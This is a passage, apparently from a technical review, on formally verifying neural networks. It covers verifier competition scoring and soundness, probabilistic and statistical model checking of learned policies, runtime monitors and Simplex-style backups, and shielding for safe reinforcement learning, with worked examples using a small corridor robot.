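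Networks can be hard to verify even after certified training, which adjusts a network so that bounds on its outputs stay tight and should make later proofs easier. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out.

Even that 5% can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. Two of the classifiers had the same training data and permitted image changes but differed in width. The verifier proved robustness for 66.0% of the images with the narrower network and left 6.6% undecided. With the wider network, it proved 60.3% and left 14.3% undecided. The true rate could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6% for the narrower network and from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wider one, so either could be more robust. Kaulen turned 60 of these tasks into a competition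 benchmark, deliberately including hard ones, and the winner solved 38.

### Rounding errors and wrong answers

Rounding errors can change a tool's answer when a property barely holds. For example, the two-neuron network satisfies N(x) ≤ 0.5, but its output is exactly 0.5 at x = 0.5. A tool that computes 0.50000001 there because of rounding might report a violation.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance. Loosening the limits can make a true property false, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. The 2026 rule requires the counterexample's input to lie exactly within its permitted range. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software, and a violation counts fully only if the output breaks the property with no tolerance.

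If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its 10 points, but its answer can't be used to penalise a tool that proved the property. So for the property N(x) ≤ 0.5, a proof and the false counterexample x = 0.5 would both earn full marks. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It stops a rounding error from discrediting a correct proof, but it sometimes rewards a wrong answer.

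The penalties also need careful reading, because they cover both false claims of proof and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, received 955 penalties, which its developer attributes to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94. Of these, 86 were on the sentence classifiers and reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

False proofs are harder to catch, because the organisers can refute one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, yet SobolBox received credit for 204 of them and only two penalties in the whole regular track. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, 77 more than the winner. ACT may have found a better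 method, but a false proof on this benchmark would probably go unnoticed, because the designers had removed the instances for which an attack found a counterexample. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

Two benchmarks test soundness directly. One contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN received its only penalty and NeuralSAT received eight. The other encodes 100 logical formulas with known answers as networks, using a translation similar to the one in Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness proof. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, received 14 penalties. The organisers eventually want to require a checkable certificate for every proof.

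A certificate for the real-number network would not cover rounding in the deployed program. PyRAT is designed to account for rounding, but its developers promise this only for calculations on CPUs, and its 2026 entry ran on a machine with a GPU. Another option is to verify the program code itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) explain in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that this is attractive because general software verifiers can already reason about floating-point arithmetic and other low-level details that the mathematical network omits.

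## Model checking: exploring a model of the system's states

Model checking uses a model that lists the states a system can be in and the steps between them. The model checker explores every reachable state and looks for a run that violates the property being checked. Often the only information it requires about the network is which action the network picks in each state, so the network can be large as long as the model around it is small enough to explore.

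### States, steps and formulas

The simplest model is a transition system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the possible transitions, the initial states, and labels for the facts true in each state. For the discrete robot, the states are the five cells, the actions are standing and moving, and cell 0 has the label "crashed".

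Suppose the robot's policy is to move when it is in cell 2 or above and to stop in cell 1. The property to check is "always not crashed". From cell 4 the checker reaches cell 3 or, if the robot slips, cell 2, and from those it reaches cells 1 and 0. Cell 0 violates the property, so the checker returns the run 4, 2, 0 as a counterexample.

The checker records the states it has visited, so it finishes even though the robot can stand still forever. A counterexample to a progress property can be an endless loop. For example, if the robot may choose its actions freely, it can stand in cell 4 forever, which violates "eventually the robot is in cell 1". The operator "until" combines safety and progress, so "not crashed until in cell 1" requires the robot to reach cell 1 without crashing on the way.

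A transition system shows that a crash is possible, but not how likely it is. A Markov decision process also gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A policy fixes the action in each state, which leaves only the random transitions and turns the process into a Markov chain. A trained network serves as the policy. The checker gives it a state as input and keeps only the transitions for the action it outputs.

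For the robot's policy, the probability of a crash follows from four short equations, where p₄ is the probability when the robot starts in cell 4, and so on:

- p₁ = 0, because the robot stops there.
- p₂ = 0.9·p₁ + 0.1·1 = 0.1
- p₃ = 0.9·p₂ + 0.1·p₁ = 0.09
- p₄ = 0.9·p₃ + 0.1·p₂ = 0.091

A robot that starts in cell 4 therefore crashes with probability 0.091, which satisfies a requirement such as "the probability of eventually crashing is at most 0.1". Engineers can write such requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a temporal logic with probabilities.

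A checker can also leave the policy unspecified and compute the best and worst results that any policy could achieve. The lowest crash probability is 0, which the robot can achieve by stopping in cell 2 instead of cell 1, for instance. But no policy reaches cell 1 safely with a probability above 0.909, which the policy above achieves. The 9.1% risk comes from requiring the robot to get that close to the wall, so further training could not remove it.

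### Four kinds of model checking

The plainest checkers visit states one at a time. The four kinds below either avoid that or add probabilities.

| Kind | How it explores the model | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Handles whole sets of states at once, using formulas such as "cell ≥ 2" | A crash is possible |
| Bounded | Follows every run up to a fixed number of steps | No crash within one step, but one within two |
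| Probabilistic | Solves equations over all reachable states | Crash probability 0.091 |
| Statistical | Simulates many runs and counts the crashes | About 0.091, give or take 0.01 |

Bounded model checking finds short counterexamples quickly, but it proves a property only if the bound covers every relevant run. A bound of three steps is enough for this robot, because it stops or crashes after at most three moves.

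Statistical model checking gives up certainty to avoid building the whole model. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, gives a sufficient number of runs:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the formula gives ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,450 runs. About 1,680 of them would end in a crash. The formula does not depend on the number of states or the size of the network, so the same number of runs is enough for a model with billions of states.

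Accuracy is expensive, however. An error of 0.001 instead of 0.01 takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.8 million. Rare events are a particular problem. If a system crashes once in 100,000 runs, there is an 83% chance that 18,450 runs contain no crash at all. The estimate of "0, give or take 0.01" would be correct but of little use to an aircraft maker. (Tail-risk bounds, which also come from sampled runs, measure how bad the worst runs are.)

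### Neural networks on a racetrack

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) applied the sampling approach to neural policies in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*. Whenever the simulated decision process reaches a choice, their tool passes the current state to the network and takes the action it returns. If that action isn't available in the state, the run moves to a "stalled" state, so the analysis also detects these mistakes.

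Their test problem was Racetrack, a grid game in which a car must reach a finish line without hitting a wall. At each step the network picks one of nine accelerations, which has no effect with probability 0.2 because the road is slippery. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 nodes each. Gros and colleagues started the car at rest in each cell of the map and estimated its chance of crashing, with the same error and confidence as in the robot example. The chance was mostly below 0.1 on a small map but exceeded 0.5 over significant areas of two larger maps.

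Average reward, the usual measure of training progress, would not have revealed some of the faults. In training, the network receives a reward of 100 for finishing and loses 20 to 50 points for crashing. On one map, increasing training from 70,000 to 90,000 practice runs raised the overall chance of finishing and slightly raised the average reward, but the chance of finishing from an area near the start fell below 0.25. On another map, a network that always began its practice runs at the starting line found a route along the bottom and never learned to drive along the top.

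The method also scaled well. Gros and colleagues made one map's grid finer in stages, until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell barely rose, and the time per starting cell grew in proportion to the size of the map, because each run was longer. The number of runs depended more on how well the network drove. A few runs are enough for a network that crashes almost every time or almost never, while a mediocre one needs many more. Covering every starting cell still took a lot of computation, and the whole scaling study used 158,377 hours of processing time.

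### Building only the states a policy reaches

Probabilistic model checking avoids sampling error but has to hold the model in memory. The tool COOL-MC (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the model smaller by building only the part that the trained policy can reach. It connects OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for training agents, to the model checker Storm. Starting from the initial state, COOL-MC gets the policy's action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. Storm then analyses the resulting Markov chain.

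How much this saves depends on the problem. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, used a model of intensive care for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Other researchers had built the model from about 17,000 patient records. It has 717 states and 25 possible treatments, each pairing one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. The trained policy could still reach all 717 states, but the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045.

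Storm computed that the best possible policy in this model saves 87.51% of patients and the worst saves 63.3%. The trained policy also saved 87.51%, but this is less impressive because the network first learned to copy an optimal policy, and during later training a shield replaced any action that was not optimal.

Gross then removed the network's inputs one at a time and recomputed the survival probability each time. The network depended mostly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, rather than on the patient's condition. A second method ranked this input as the most important in 93.4% of states. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose. That works perfectly in the model, so checking the survival probability alone would not have revealed it. But it could fail for patients whom the model represents badly.

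A second study, by Gross (2026) in *COOL-MC*, examines the maintenance of three bridges that share a budget. Each year the policy chooses between doing nothing, minor repairs, major repairs and replacement for each bridge, which makes 64 combinations. The trained policy had a 3.5% chance of violating the safety requirement within 20 years, and it focused far more on the first bridge than on the others. Gross invented the rates at which the bridges deteriorate, so the 3.5% is not an estimate for real bridges, but the result does show that this training left a risk that another policy would have avoided entirely.

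COOL-MC originally handled policies that always choose the same action in the same state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the approach to policies that choose at random. The network can be of any size, but the states and actions must be discrete, and the policy must base each choice only on the current state. A policy with memory needs a model whose states include the relevant history, which makes the model larger.

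### State explosion

The number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of components. One robot in the corridor has five states, two robots have 25, and ten have almost ten million. This state explosion has always been the main obstacle to model checking.

Model checking ran into the same difficulty on a small medical classifier. *FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) used the model checker nuXmv on a network with 20 hidden nodes that distinguishes two types of leukaemia from the activity of a few genes. For each test sample, FANNet starts with a wide range of possible measurement errors and narrows it until no error in the range changes the network's answer. All 32 samples that the network classified correctly kept the same classification with errors of up to 11% in every input, and some did so even with errors of 50%.

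FANNet considers only whole percentages, so the result doesn't exclude a failure at 10.5%, for example. Its counterexamples also revealed a bias. About 70% of the training samples came from one type of leukaemia, and samples of the other type were more likely to be misclassified when errors were added.

FANNet gave every combination of errors its own states. Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023), in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, report what this cost on a heart-disease classifier with errors in four inputs:

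| Errors allowed | Combinations | States | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 3⁴ = 81 | 163 | 430 s |
| Up to 2% | 5⁴ = 625 | 1,251 | 13,770 s |
| Up to 10% | 21⁴ = 194,481 | 388,963 | 87,800 s |

Their new version, FANNet+, represents the errors by a symbol instead of listing them. Only three states remain: the initial state, "correct" and "misclassified". The limits on the errors move into the formula, which now requires that either the answer is always correct or the error exceeds its limit. The formula is harder to check, but the average times fell to between 3 and 15 seconds. (Newcomb and Ochoa classify the original FANNet as symbolic. Its tool is, but the 2023 paper describes the way it listed the errors as explicit.)

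For properties that cover a large region of inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, the formula can become too large as well. FANNet+ then keeps some inputs symbolic and picks random values for the others. Every counterexample it finds this way is genuine, so Naseer and colleagues call the method sound but incomplete. The random version is not sound in the usual sense, because finding no counterexample doesn't prove that the property holds for the values it didn't try.

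### Smaller models of agents and recurrent networks

Another remedy for state explosion is an abstract model, which merges states whose differences don't matter for the property being checked. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, El Mqirmi and colleagues (2021) do this for several agents that learn together. Their framework, Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning, starts with a Markov game, a decision process in which each agent chooses an action and their combined actions determine the probabilities of the next state. It automatically generates a smaller "abstract Markov game" and checks the agents' joint policies on it.

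For example, if the only requirement is that two robots in the corridor never occupy the same cell, the distance between them may be enough to describe the state. That reduces 25 states to five. But the abstract model must allow every move that any of the merged states allows, or it could miss a collision.

Recurrent networks need a different kind of abstraction because their hidden state is a list of real numbers, which does not divide naturally into finitely many states. Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2021) learn a finite automaton that imitates the network. The automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) builds the automaton by testing which sequences the network accepts.

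Statistical model checking then searches for a sequence that the automaton accepts but the specification forbids. Khmelnitsky and colleagues run each such sequence on the network. If the network also accepts it, the fault is real; otherwise the automaton was wrong, and they use the sequence to correct it. This resembles the refinement loop in SMT solving, except that a learned automaton is not an over-approximation. It may lack rare behaviour of the network, so finding no such sequence is only statistical evidence that the network meets the specification.

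Liang and colleagues (2024) instead track the recurrent network's possible hidden states as polyhedra, much as reachability tools do. They simplify polyhedra that have too many corners, and use random sampling to estimate how likely the network is to satisfy a property.

### The gap between the model and reality

A model checker can give an exact answer for a model that doesn't match the real system. If the model gives the robot a 0.1 chance of slipping but the real chance is 0.2, the robot's chance of crashing is 0.168 rather than the computed 0.091.

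Some of the gap comes from simplifying the network. Nenchev (2025) applied bounded model checking to a simplified version of a network for adaptive cruise control. Newcomb and Ochoa point out that the simplified version may lack some behaviours of the real system, so engineers should combine this approach with other techniques. Tools that run the trained network itself, such as COOL-MC and the one that Gros and colleagues built, avoid this problem.

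They still depend on a model of the surroundings. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), deep statistical model checking requires a formal, executable model. The sepsis model, for example, groups patients into 716 clusters and reflects how hospitals treated them between 2001 and 2012. In Racetrack, the network receives the car's exact position and speed. Checking a car that steers by camera would also require a model of how each state looks in an image, which Gros and colleagues leave to future work.

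One way to deal with an uncertain model is to vary it. Gros and colleagues took a network that had learned to drive with a 20% chance of failed accelerations and tested it with a 50% chance. They also used a probabilistic model checker to compute the best result any policy could achieve under the same conditions, to separate the network's faults from bad luck. The network came close to that result only near the finish line. Such a test covers only the variations someone thought to include, but it doesn't require retraining the network.

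Engineers can also restrict model checking to a part of the system that already has discrete states. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes a household robot, the Care-O-bot, whose movements, speech and lights follow groups of high-level rules. Researchers used model checking on the robot's decisions, which are much easier to represent in a finite model than the physical house is.

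Tests on real hardware remain necessary. Farrell and colleagues also describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris, with 20 formal requirements. Some requirements seemed to hold in simulation, but tests on a physical arm exposed hardware limits that had not shown up in simulation. When the engineers deliberately introduced faults, monitors running alongside the system could detect them.

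## Runtime verification: checking the system while it runs

Runtime verification checks the system's current run instead of exploring a model of all possible runs. A simple monitor needs no model of the network or its surroundings, so it avoids both state explosion and the gap between model and reality, but it proves nothing about runs it hasn't observed.

Newcomb and Ochoa describe three steps, which for the continuous robot look like this:

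1. Write the property in a formal language: "always, gap ≥ 0.5".
2. Generate a monitor from the formula. Here it is a small program that compares each new gap with 0.5 and reports a violation if the gap is smaller.
3. Connect the monitor to the running system, in this case by sending it the readings of the robot's distance sensor.

Engineers could easily write this monitor by hand. Automatic generation is more useful for properties such as "whenever the gap falls below 1 metre, the robot stops within 2 seconds", because the monitor then needs a clock and a record of past events.

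The monitor's verdict on the observed run is correct if its input is correct. If the sensor overstates every gap by 0.3 metres, the monitor will accept a true gap of 0.3 metres.

### Signal temporal logic and the robustness score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a temporal logic for quantities that vary over time, such as distance and speed. Its formulas combine conditions like gap ≥ 0.5 with "and", "or", "not" and temporal operators, which can have time limits. Besides a yes-or-no verdict, STL gives each run a robustness score, calculated as follows:

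- For the condition gap ≥ 0.5, the score at each moment is the gap minus 0.5.
- "Not" reverses the sign of a score. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Suppose four successive measurements give gaps of 4, 3, 1.9 and 0.8 metres. The margins above 0.5 are 3.5, 2.5, 1.4 and 0.3, so the score for "always, gap ≥ 0.5" is 0.3. For "eventually, gap ≤ 1", the margins are −3, −2, −0.9 and 0.2, so the score is 0.2. A formula that requires both also scores 0.2.

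A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it violates the formula. The size of the score indicates how much sensor error the result can tolerate. If every reading is accurate to within 0.2 metres, a score of 0.3 establishes that the actual gaps were large enough.

In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) use these scores to evaluate robot policies without access to the networks inside them, as a regulator might have to. They record many runs and calculate three figures for each rule: the sum of the scores, the lowest score, and the average score among violating runs. They don't compare scores between rules, because margins of 0.3 metres and 0.3 metres per second have no common scale.

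Sakano and colleagues tested six rules, three on a driver in the video game *Mario Kart* and three on a mobile robot. After they used the scores to adjust the training rewards and retrained the policies, the share of runs that satisfied a rule rose by 43.8% on average. The sum of the scores improved for all six rules, but the violations became milder for only three. The remaining failures can therefore be as bad as before, or worse, even when more runs satisfy a rule.

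Robustness scores can also help choose between networks while a system is in use. In a study in the review by Guissouma and colleagues (2023), a vehicle receives several retrained networks over the air and runs them in parallel with the active one. Monitors check STL properties for all of them, and a new network replaces the active one if it proves more robust or safer. This comparison is probably more reliable for predictions than for steering commands, because an inactive network's commands don't affect the vehicle's path.

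### Monitors of inputs and outputs

A monitor that reads only a network's inputs and outputs can work with a network of any size or type. Tripuramallu and colleagues (2024) generate such monitors from valued discrete timed automata, which are state machines that store data values and count time in steps. For example, a monitor could check that a classifier does not switch from "stop sign" to "speed limit" and back within three camera frames.

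This kind of monitor can check timing and consistency, but usually not whether a label is correct. If the classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign in every frame, its outputs are consistent and the monitor raises no alarm. The robot's monitor avoids this problem because a distance sensor measures the gap independently of the network.

Farrell and colleagues describe a similar monitor in a robotics competition set in a simulated warehouse. It checks the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human operator against limits derived from safety standards for robots that work alongside people.

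RV4Rasa (Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) monitors chatbots built with the Rasa software framework. It depends on the chatbot's own language-understanding component, so its verdict may be wrong if that component misinterprets a message. The approach may also suit language-model agents, whose calls to other programs are already structured.

### Monitors of neuron activation patterns

Another kind of monitor checks for signs that an input is unlike the training data, because networks are often unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. It compares the values of selected neurons, usually in a layer near the output, with the values they took on the training data, since comparing images pixel by pixel would not work well.

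Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, describes two ways to do this:

- A min-max monitor records the lowest and highest value of each neuron across the training data. In operation, it gives a warning if any neuron leaves its range.
- An on-off monitor records which combinations of neurons exceed fixed thresholds, and gives a warning when a new combination occurs.

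The original on-off monitor, in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), stores the combinations in a binary decision diagram, a compact representation of a set of true-or-false patterns. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers the method monitors only the neurons that most influence the output. It can also accept combinations that differ from a recorded one in a few neurons, which reduces false alarms.

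False alarms are the main practical problem. The training data is only a sample, and small changes in lighting can move a neuron slightly outside its recorded range. According to Cheng, a false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for autonomous driving.

Cheng's solution is to build the monitor from small regions around the training inputs, not just the inputs. For each training input, the method changes every input value by up to Δ and uses reachability analysis to bound the resulting neuron values. The min-max monitor records these bounds. The on-off monitor accepts both states of a neuron if the threshold lies between its bounds. As a result, an input within Δ of any training input can never cause a warning. Engineers can apply the changes at a later layer instead of at the input.

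The two-neuron network illustrates the method's uses and limits. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The first hidden node's values range from 0 to 0.4, and the second node's value is always 0. With Δ = 0.1, the first range grows to 0–0.5 and the second stays the same.

| New input x | Values of the hidden nodes | Ordinary min-max monitor | Robust monitor, Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 and 0 | Warning | No warning |
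| 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.4 | Warning | Warning |
| −0.8 | 0 and 0 | No warning | No warning |

The robust monitor removes the false alarm at 0.45 and still detects 0.9. Both monitors miss −0.8, which is far from all the training inputs but produces the same hidden values as x = 0. A warning from the robust monitor proves that no training input is within Δ, but an input can be farther than Δ from all of them without triggering a warning. A larger Δ or looser bounds widen the accepted ranges, so the monitor may miss more such inputs.

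Cheng tested the method on a laboratory race track, with a network that plans a vehicle's path from camera images. The robust construction cut the false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, although Cheng gives no figures for this. Some other monitors had no false alarms but were of little use because they rarely gave any warning.

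Even a false-alarm rate of 0.125% may be too high. If the rate applies to each image and a camera takes ten images per second, there will be a false alarm every 80 seconds on average. Braking hard at each one would be dangerous, so the car has to respond mildly or wait for several warnings in a row.

### Switching to a verified backup

A monitor that only detects violations may act too late. In the run with gaps of 4, 3, 1.9 and 0.8 metres, the robustness score is still positive at the last measurement, but the robot moved 1.1 metres in each of the last two steps, and another such step would take it into the wall. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) points out that most runtime-verification methods judge only the events so far, without considering what the surroundings could do next.

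The Simplex architecture combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. The safety proof covers the monitor, the switch and the backup. The main controller can be a neural network of any size, because its mistakes don't compromise safety as long as the monitor switches in time.

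Suppose the robot can't change speed instantly. It is moving at 2 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and receives a new command every half second. If it keeps its speed for one more period, it travels 1 metre, and braking then takes another metre. With the required gap of 0.5 metres, the total is 2.5 metres, so the monitor can let the robot keep its speed only if the current gap is larger than that. Otherwise, the backup has to brake now.

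Aviation uses this idea for human pilots as well as for networks. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system recovered it. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, covers an industry standard for such systems on unmanned aircraft.

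The review's main example of this approach is the flight-tested collision-avoidance system by Cofer and colleagues (2022). Boeing developed the system's neural network, which Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) describe in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*. The network learned in a simplified two-dimensional simulation with one other aircraft, which did not react. When a conflict arises, it plans a route of 20 waypoints covering the next 400 seconds. In over 10,000 simulated encounters, it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its original route 98% of the time.

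Osipychev and colleagues conclude that a 2% failure rate is too high for the network to run without a monitor. In most of the failures, however, the aircraft started so close together that the conflict was probably inevitable. A backup that took over at the same moment would presumably have failed too, so some of these cases require earlier detection instead.

Cofer (2023) explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the demonstration involved two aircraft. One acted as the intruder and broadcast its position. When the other received an alert, the network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route. The monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft and checked whether each route kept them far enough apart. A selector then chose between the routes. The selector's code came from a formal specification, with a proof of correctness at each step of the translation.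 The team used SMT solving to analyse the monitor's design.

The scenarios included encounters from different directions, a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. The network flew on a Cessna 208 in Washington State in 2021. Cofer gives no figures for the distances between the aircraft or for how often the backup took over, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the system reduces risk. An earlier demonstration used the same architecture for an aircraft that taxis with a neural network. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that this system stayed safe despite defects in the network.

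The team later analysed the collision-avoidance network with Marabou, the SMT-based verifier. When the intruder was flying in the same direction and less than 2,750 metres away, the network always turned the aircraft away, as intended. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A monitor with a backup can limit the harm from such a fault before anyone has found it, and engineers can use the verifier to find out what to fix.

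### Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning

An agent that learns by trial and error is especially hard to verify in advance, because its behaviour keeps changing. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by proving that a set of actions is safe and restricting the agent to that set, within which it can learn freely. The review includes the version published in 2021.

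The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. Its central formula is

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe.

Here "init" describes the permitted starting states, "ctrl" chooses an action, and "plant" gives the differential equations for how the system then moves. The star means "ctrl" and "plant" can repeat in sequence any number of times, and the square brackets mean "safe" holds in every state the system can reach. "ctrl" can choose any action that satisfies a stated condition, so one proof covers every controller that obeys the condition, including a half-trained network.

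For a robot approaching a wall, the condition is that it can still stop in time after carrying out the chosen action:

2B(d − m) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

Here d is the gap, m is the margin to keep, v is the speed, a is the chosen acceleration, B is the braking strength and T is the time until the next decision. With the numbers used above and a margin of 0.5 metres, the robot may brake if the gap exceeds 1.5 metres, keep its speed if it exceeds 2.5 metres, and accelerate at 2 metres per second squared if it exceeds 4 metres.

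KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, can prove the formula with an invariant, much as an SMT solver proves that a closed loop is safe forever. For the robot, the invariant is "braking now would still preserve the margin", or 2B(d − m) > v². It holds in the robot's starting state and implies that the gap is larger than the margin. Every action that satisfies the condition leaves enough room to brake at the next decision, so the invariant holds again.

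Hunt and colleagues extract a monitor from the proved formula and place it between the agent and its surroundings. An object detector finds the relevant objects in the camera image. The monitor then checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it with a random safe one if it is unsafe, so the method resembles shielding. Hunt and colleagues prove that every state the agent visits is safe, both during and after training. They also prove that a learning algorithm that would find the best policy without the monitor will find the best safe policy with it.

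They compared the method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in four simple simulated tasks. The table gives median results over at least four training runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with monitor | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting X's and avoiding O's | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
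| Reaching a goal past obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clearing up items among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The monitor prevented all unsafe actions and reduced the reward little or not at all. In the car task it nearly doubled the reward, because safe driving was also the best way to earn it. The last task, by contrast, rewards unsafe behavior, because hitting an obstacle creates more items to clear up, each of which earns a reward. A monitor is particularly useful in such cases, since it keeps the agent safe even when the designers have chosen the wrong reward.

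The proof's least certain assumption is that the object detector always locates every relevant object to within a known error. Hunt and colleagues trained the detector on artificial images made from one picture of each object and one background. This was enough for their simple graphics, but a detector on a real road might miss a pedestrian, and then the proof would not apply.

The equations of motion must be right as well. An earlier method, Justified Speculative Control, has a second monitor that checks whether the system moves as the model predicts. Könighofer and colleagues explain that if it doesn't, the agent may take actions outside the verified set, and can use what it learned in training to return towards states that the model covers. Hunt and colleagues use only the monitor for actions. If ice halved the robot's braking strength, the robot would need 2 metres to stop from 2 metres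 per second, but the monitor would still calculate 1 metre.

Adelt and colleagues (2021) apply differential dynamic logic to agents built in Simulink, a widely used engineering tool. A contract specifies which actions the agent may take in each observed situation. They translate the Simulink model into the logic, represent the agent as an arbitrary choice among the permitted actions, and prove that the whole closed loop is safe. Monitors then ensure that the trained agent obeys the contract.

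## Shielding: replacing unsafe actions before they are taken

A shield checks each action an agent chooses and blocks those that could lead to an unsafe state, even many steps later. Hunt and colleagues' monitor does this too, but engineers had to supply the condition for a safe action and prove it correct with a theorem prover. With a shield, an algorithm computes the permitted actions from a temporal-logic formula and a finite model of the agent's surroundings.

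Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues extended shielding to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). As with a runtime monitor, the agent can be a network of any size. The model of its surroundings can be a simple over-approximation that covers only what matters for safety.

### Solving a safety game

The algorithm treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome the model allows, however unlikely. The agent wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does, and a standard fixed-point iteration finds it:

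1. Let W₀ be the set of all states that are not themselves unsafe.
2. Let Wᵢ₊₁ contain each state in Wᵢ that has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in Wᵢ.
3. Repeat step 2 until the set stops changing.

The set can only shrink, so the iteration always terminates if the model is finite. In each state, the shield permits exactly the actions whose possible outcomes are all in the final set.

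For the discrete robot, W₀ consists of cells 1 to 4. The robot can stand still in any of them, so step 2 removes nothing. Moving from cell 4 or 3 always ends in one of these cells, so the shield permits it. Moving from cell 2 can end in cell 0 if the robot slips, so the shield forbids it, and it forbids moving from cell 1 for the same reason. The shield reduces the policy's crash probability from 0.091 to 0.

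The iteration removes more cells when the robot can't always stop. Suppose cells 3 and 2 lie on a slope where the robot has to keep moving. The first round removes cell 2, because the only action there may end in a collision. The second round removes cell 3, because moving from there may end in cell 2. Cells 4 and 1 remain, and the shield now forbids moving from cell 4, although no single step from there can reach the wall.

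Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and once it opens it must stay open for at least three seconds. The safety game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could then fill the tank.

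Such shields provably have two properties, correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that the agent never violates the formula as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

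A shield can act before or after the agent's choice. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In cell 2, the robot's list contains only "stand still". A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. If the robot chooses to move from cell 2, the shield makes it stand still instead.

The post-posed version also works with an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. If the shield is used during training, however, the designer has to decide what reward the agent receives when its action is replaced. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. The agent can receive a penalty for the unsafe choice, or it can receive the reward that the replacement earned. The second option doesn't discourage unsafe choices. Even the penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop making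 them, so in both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

The agent can also give the shield a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. This interferes less with the agent's preferences and lets the agent learn about several actions in one step.

### Over-caution and tolerated risk

A strict shield blocks an action that could cause an accident, whether the accident is certain or has a one-in-a-million chance. If the robot's task is to reach cell 1, the shield lowers its probability of getting there safely from 0.909 to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because the robot has to stop in cell 2 unless it happens to slip from cell 3 to cell 1.

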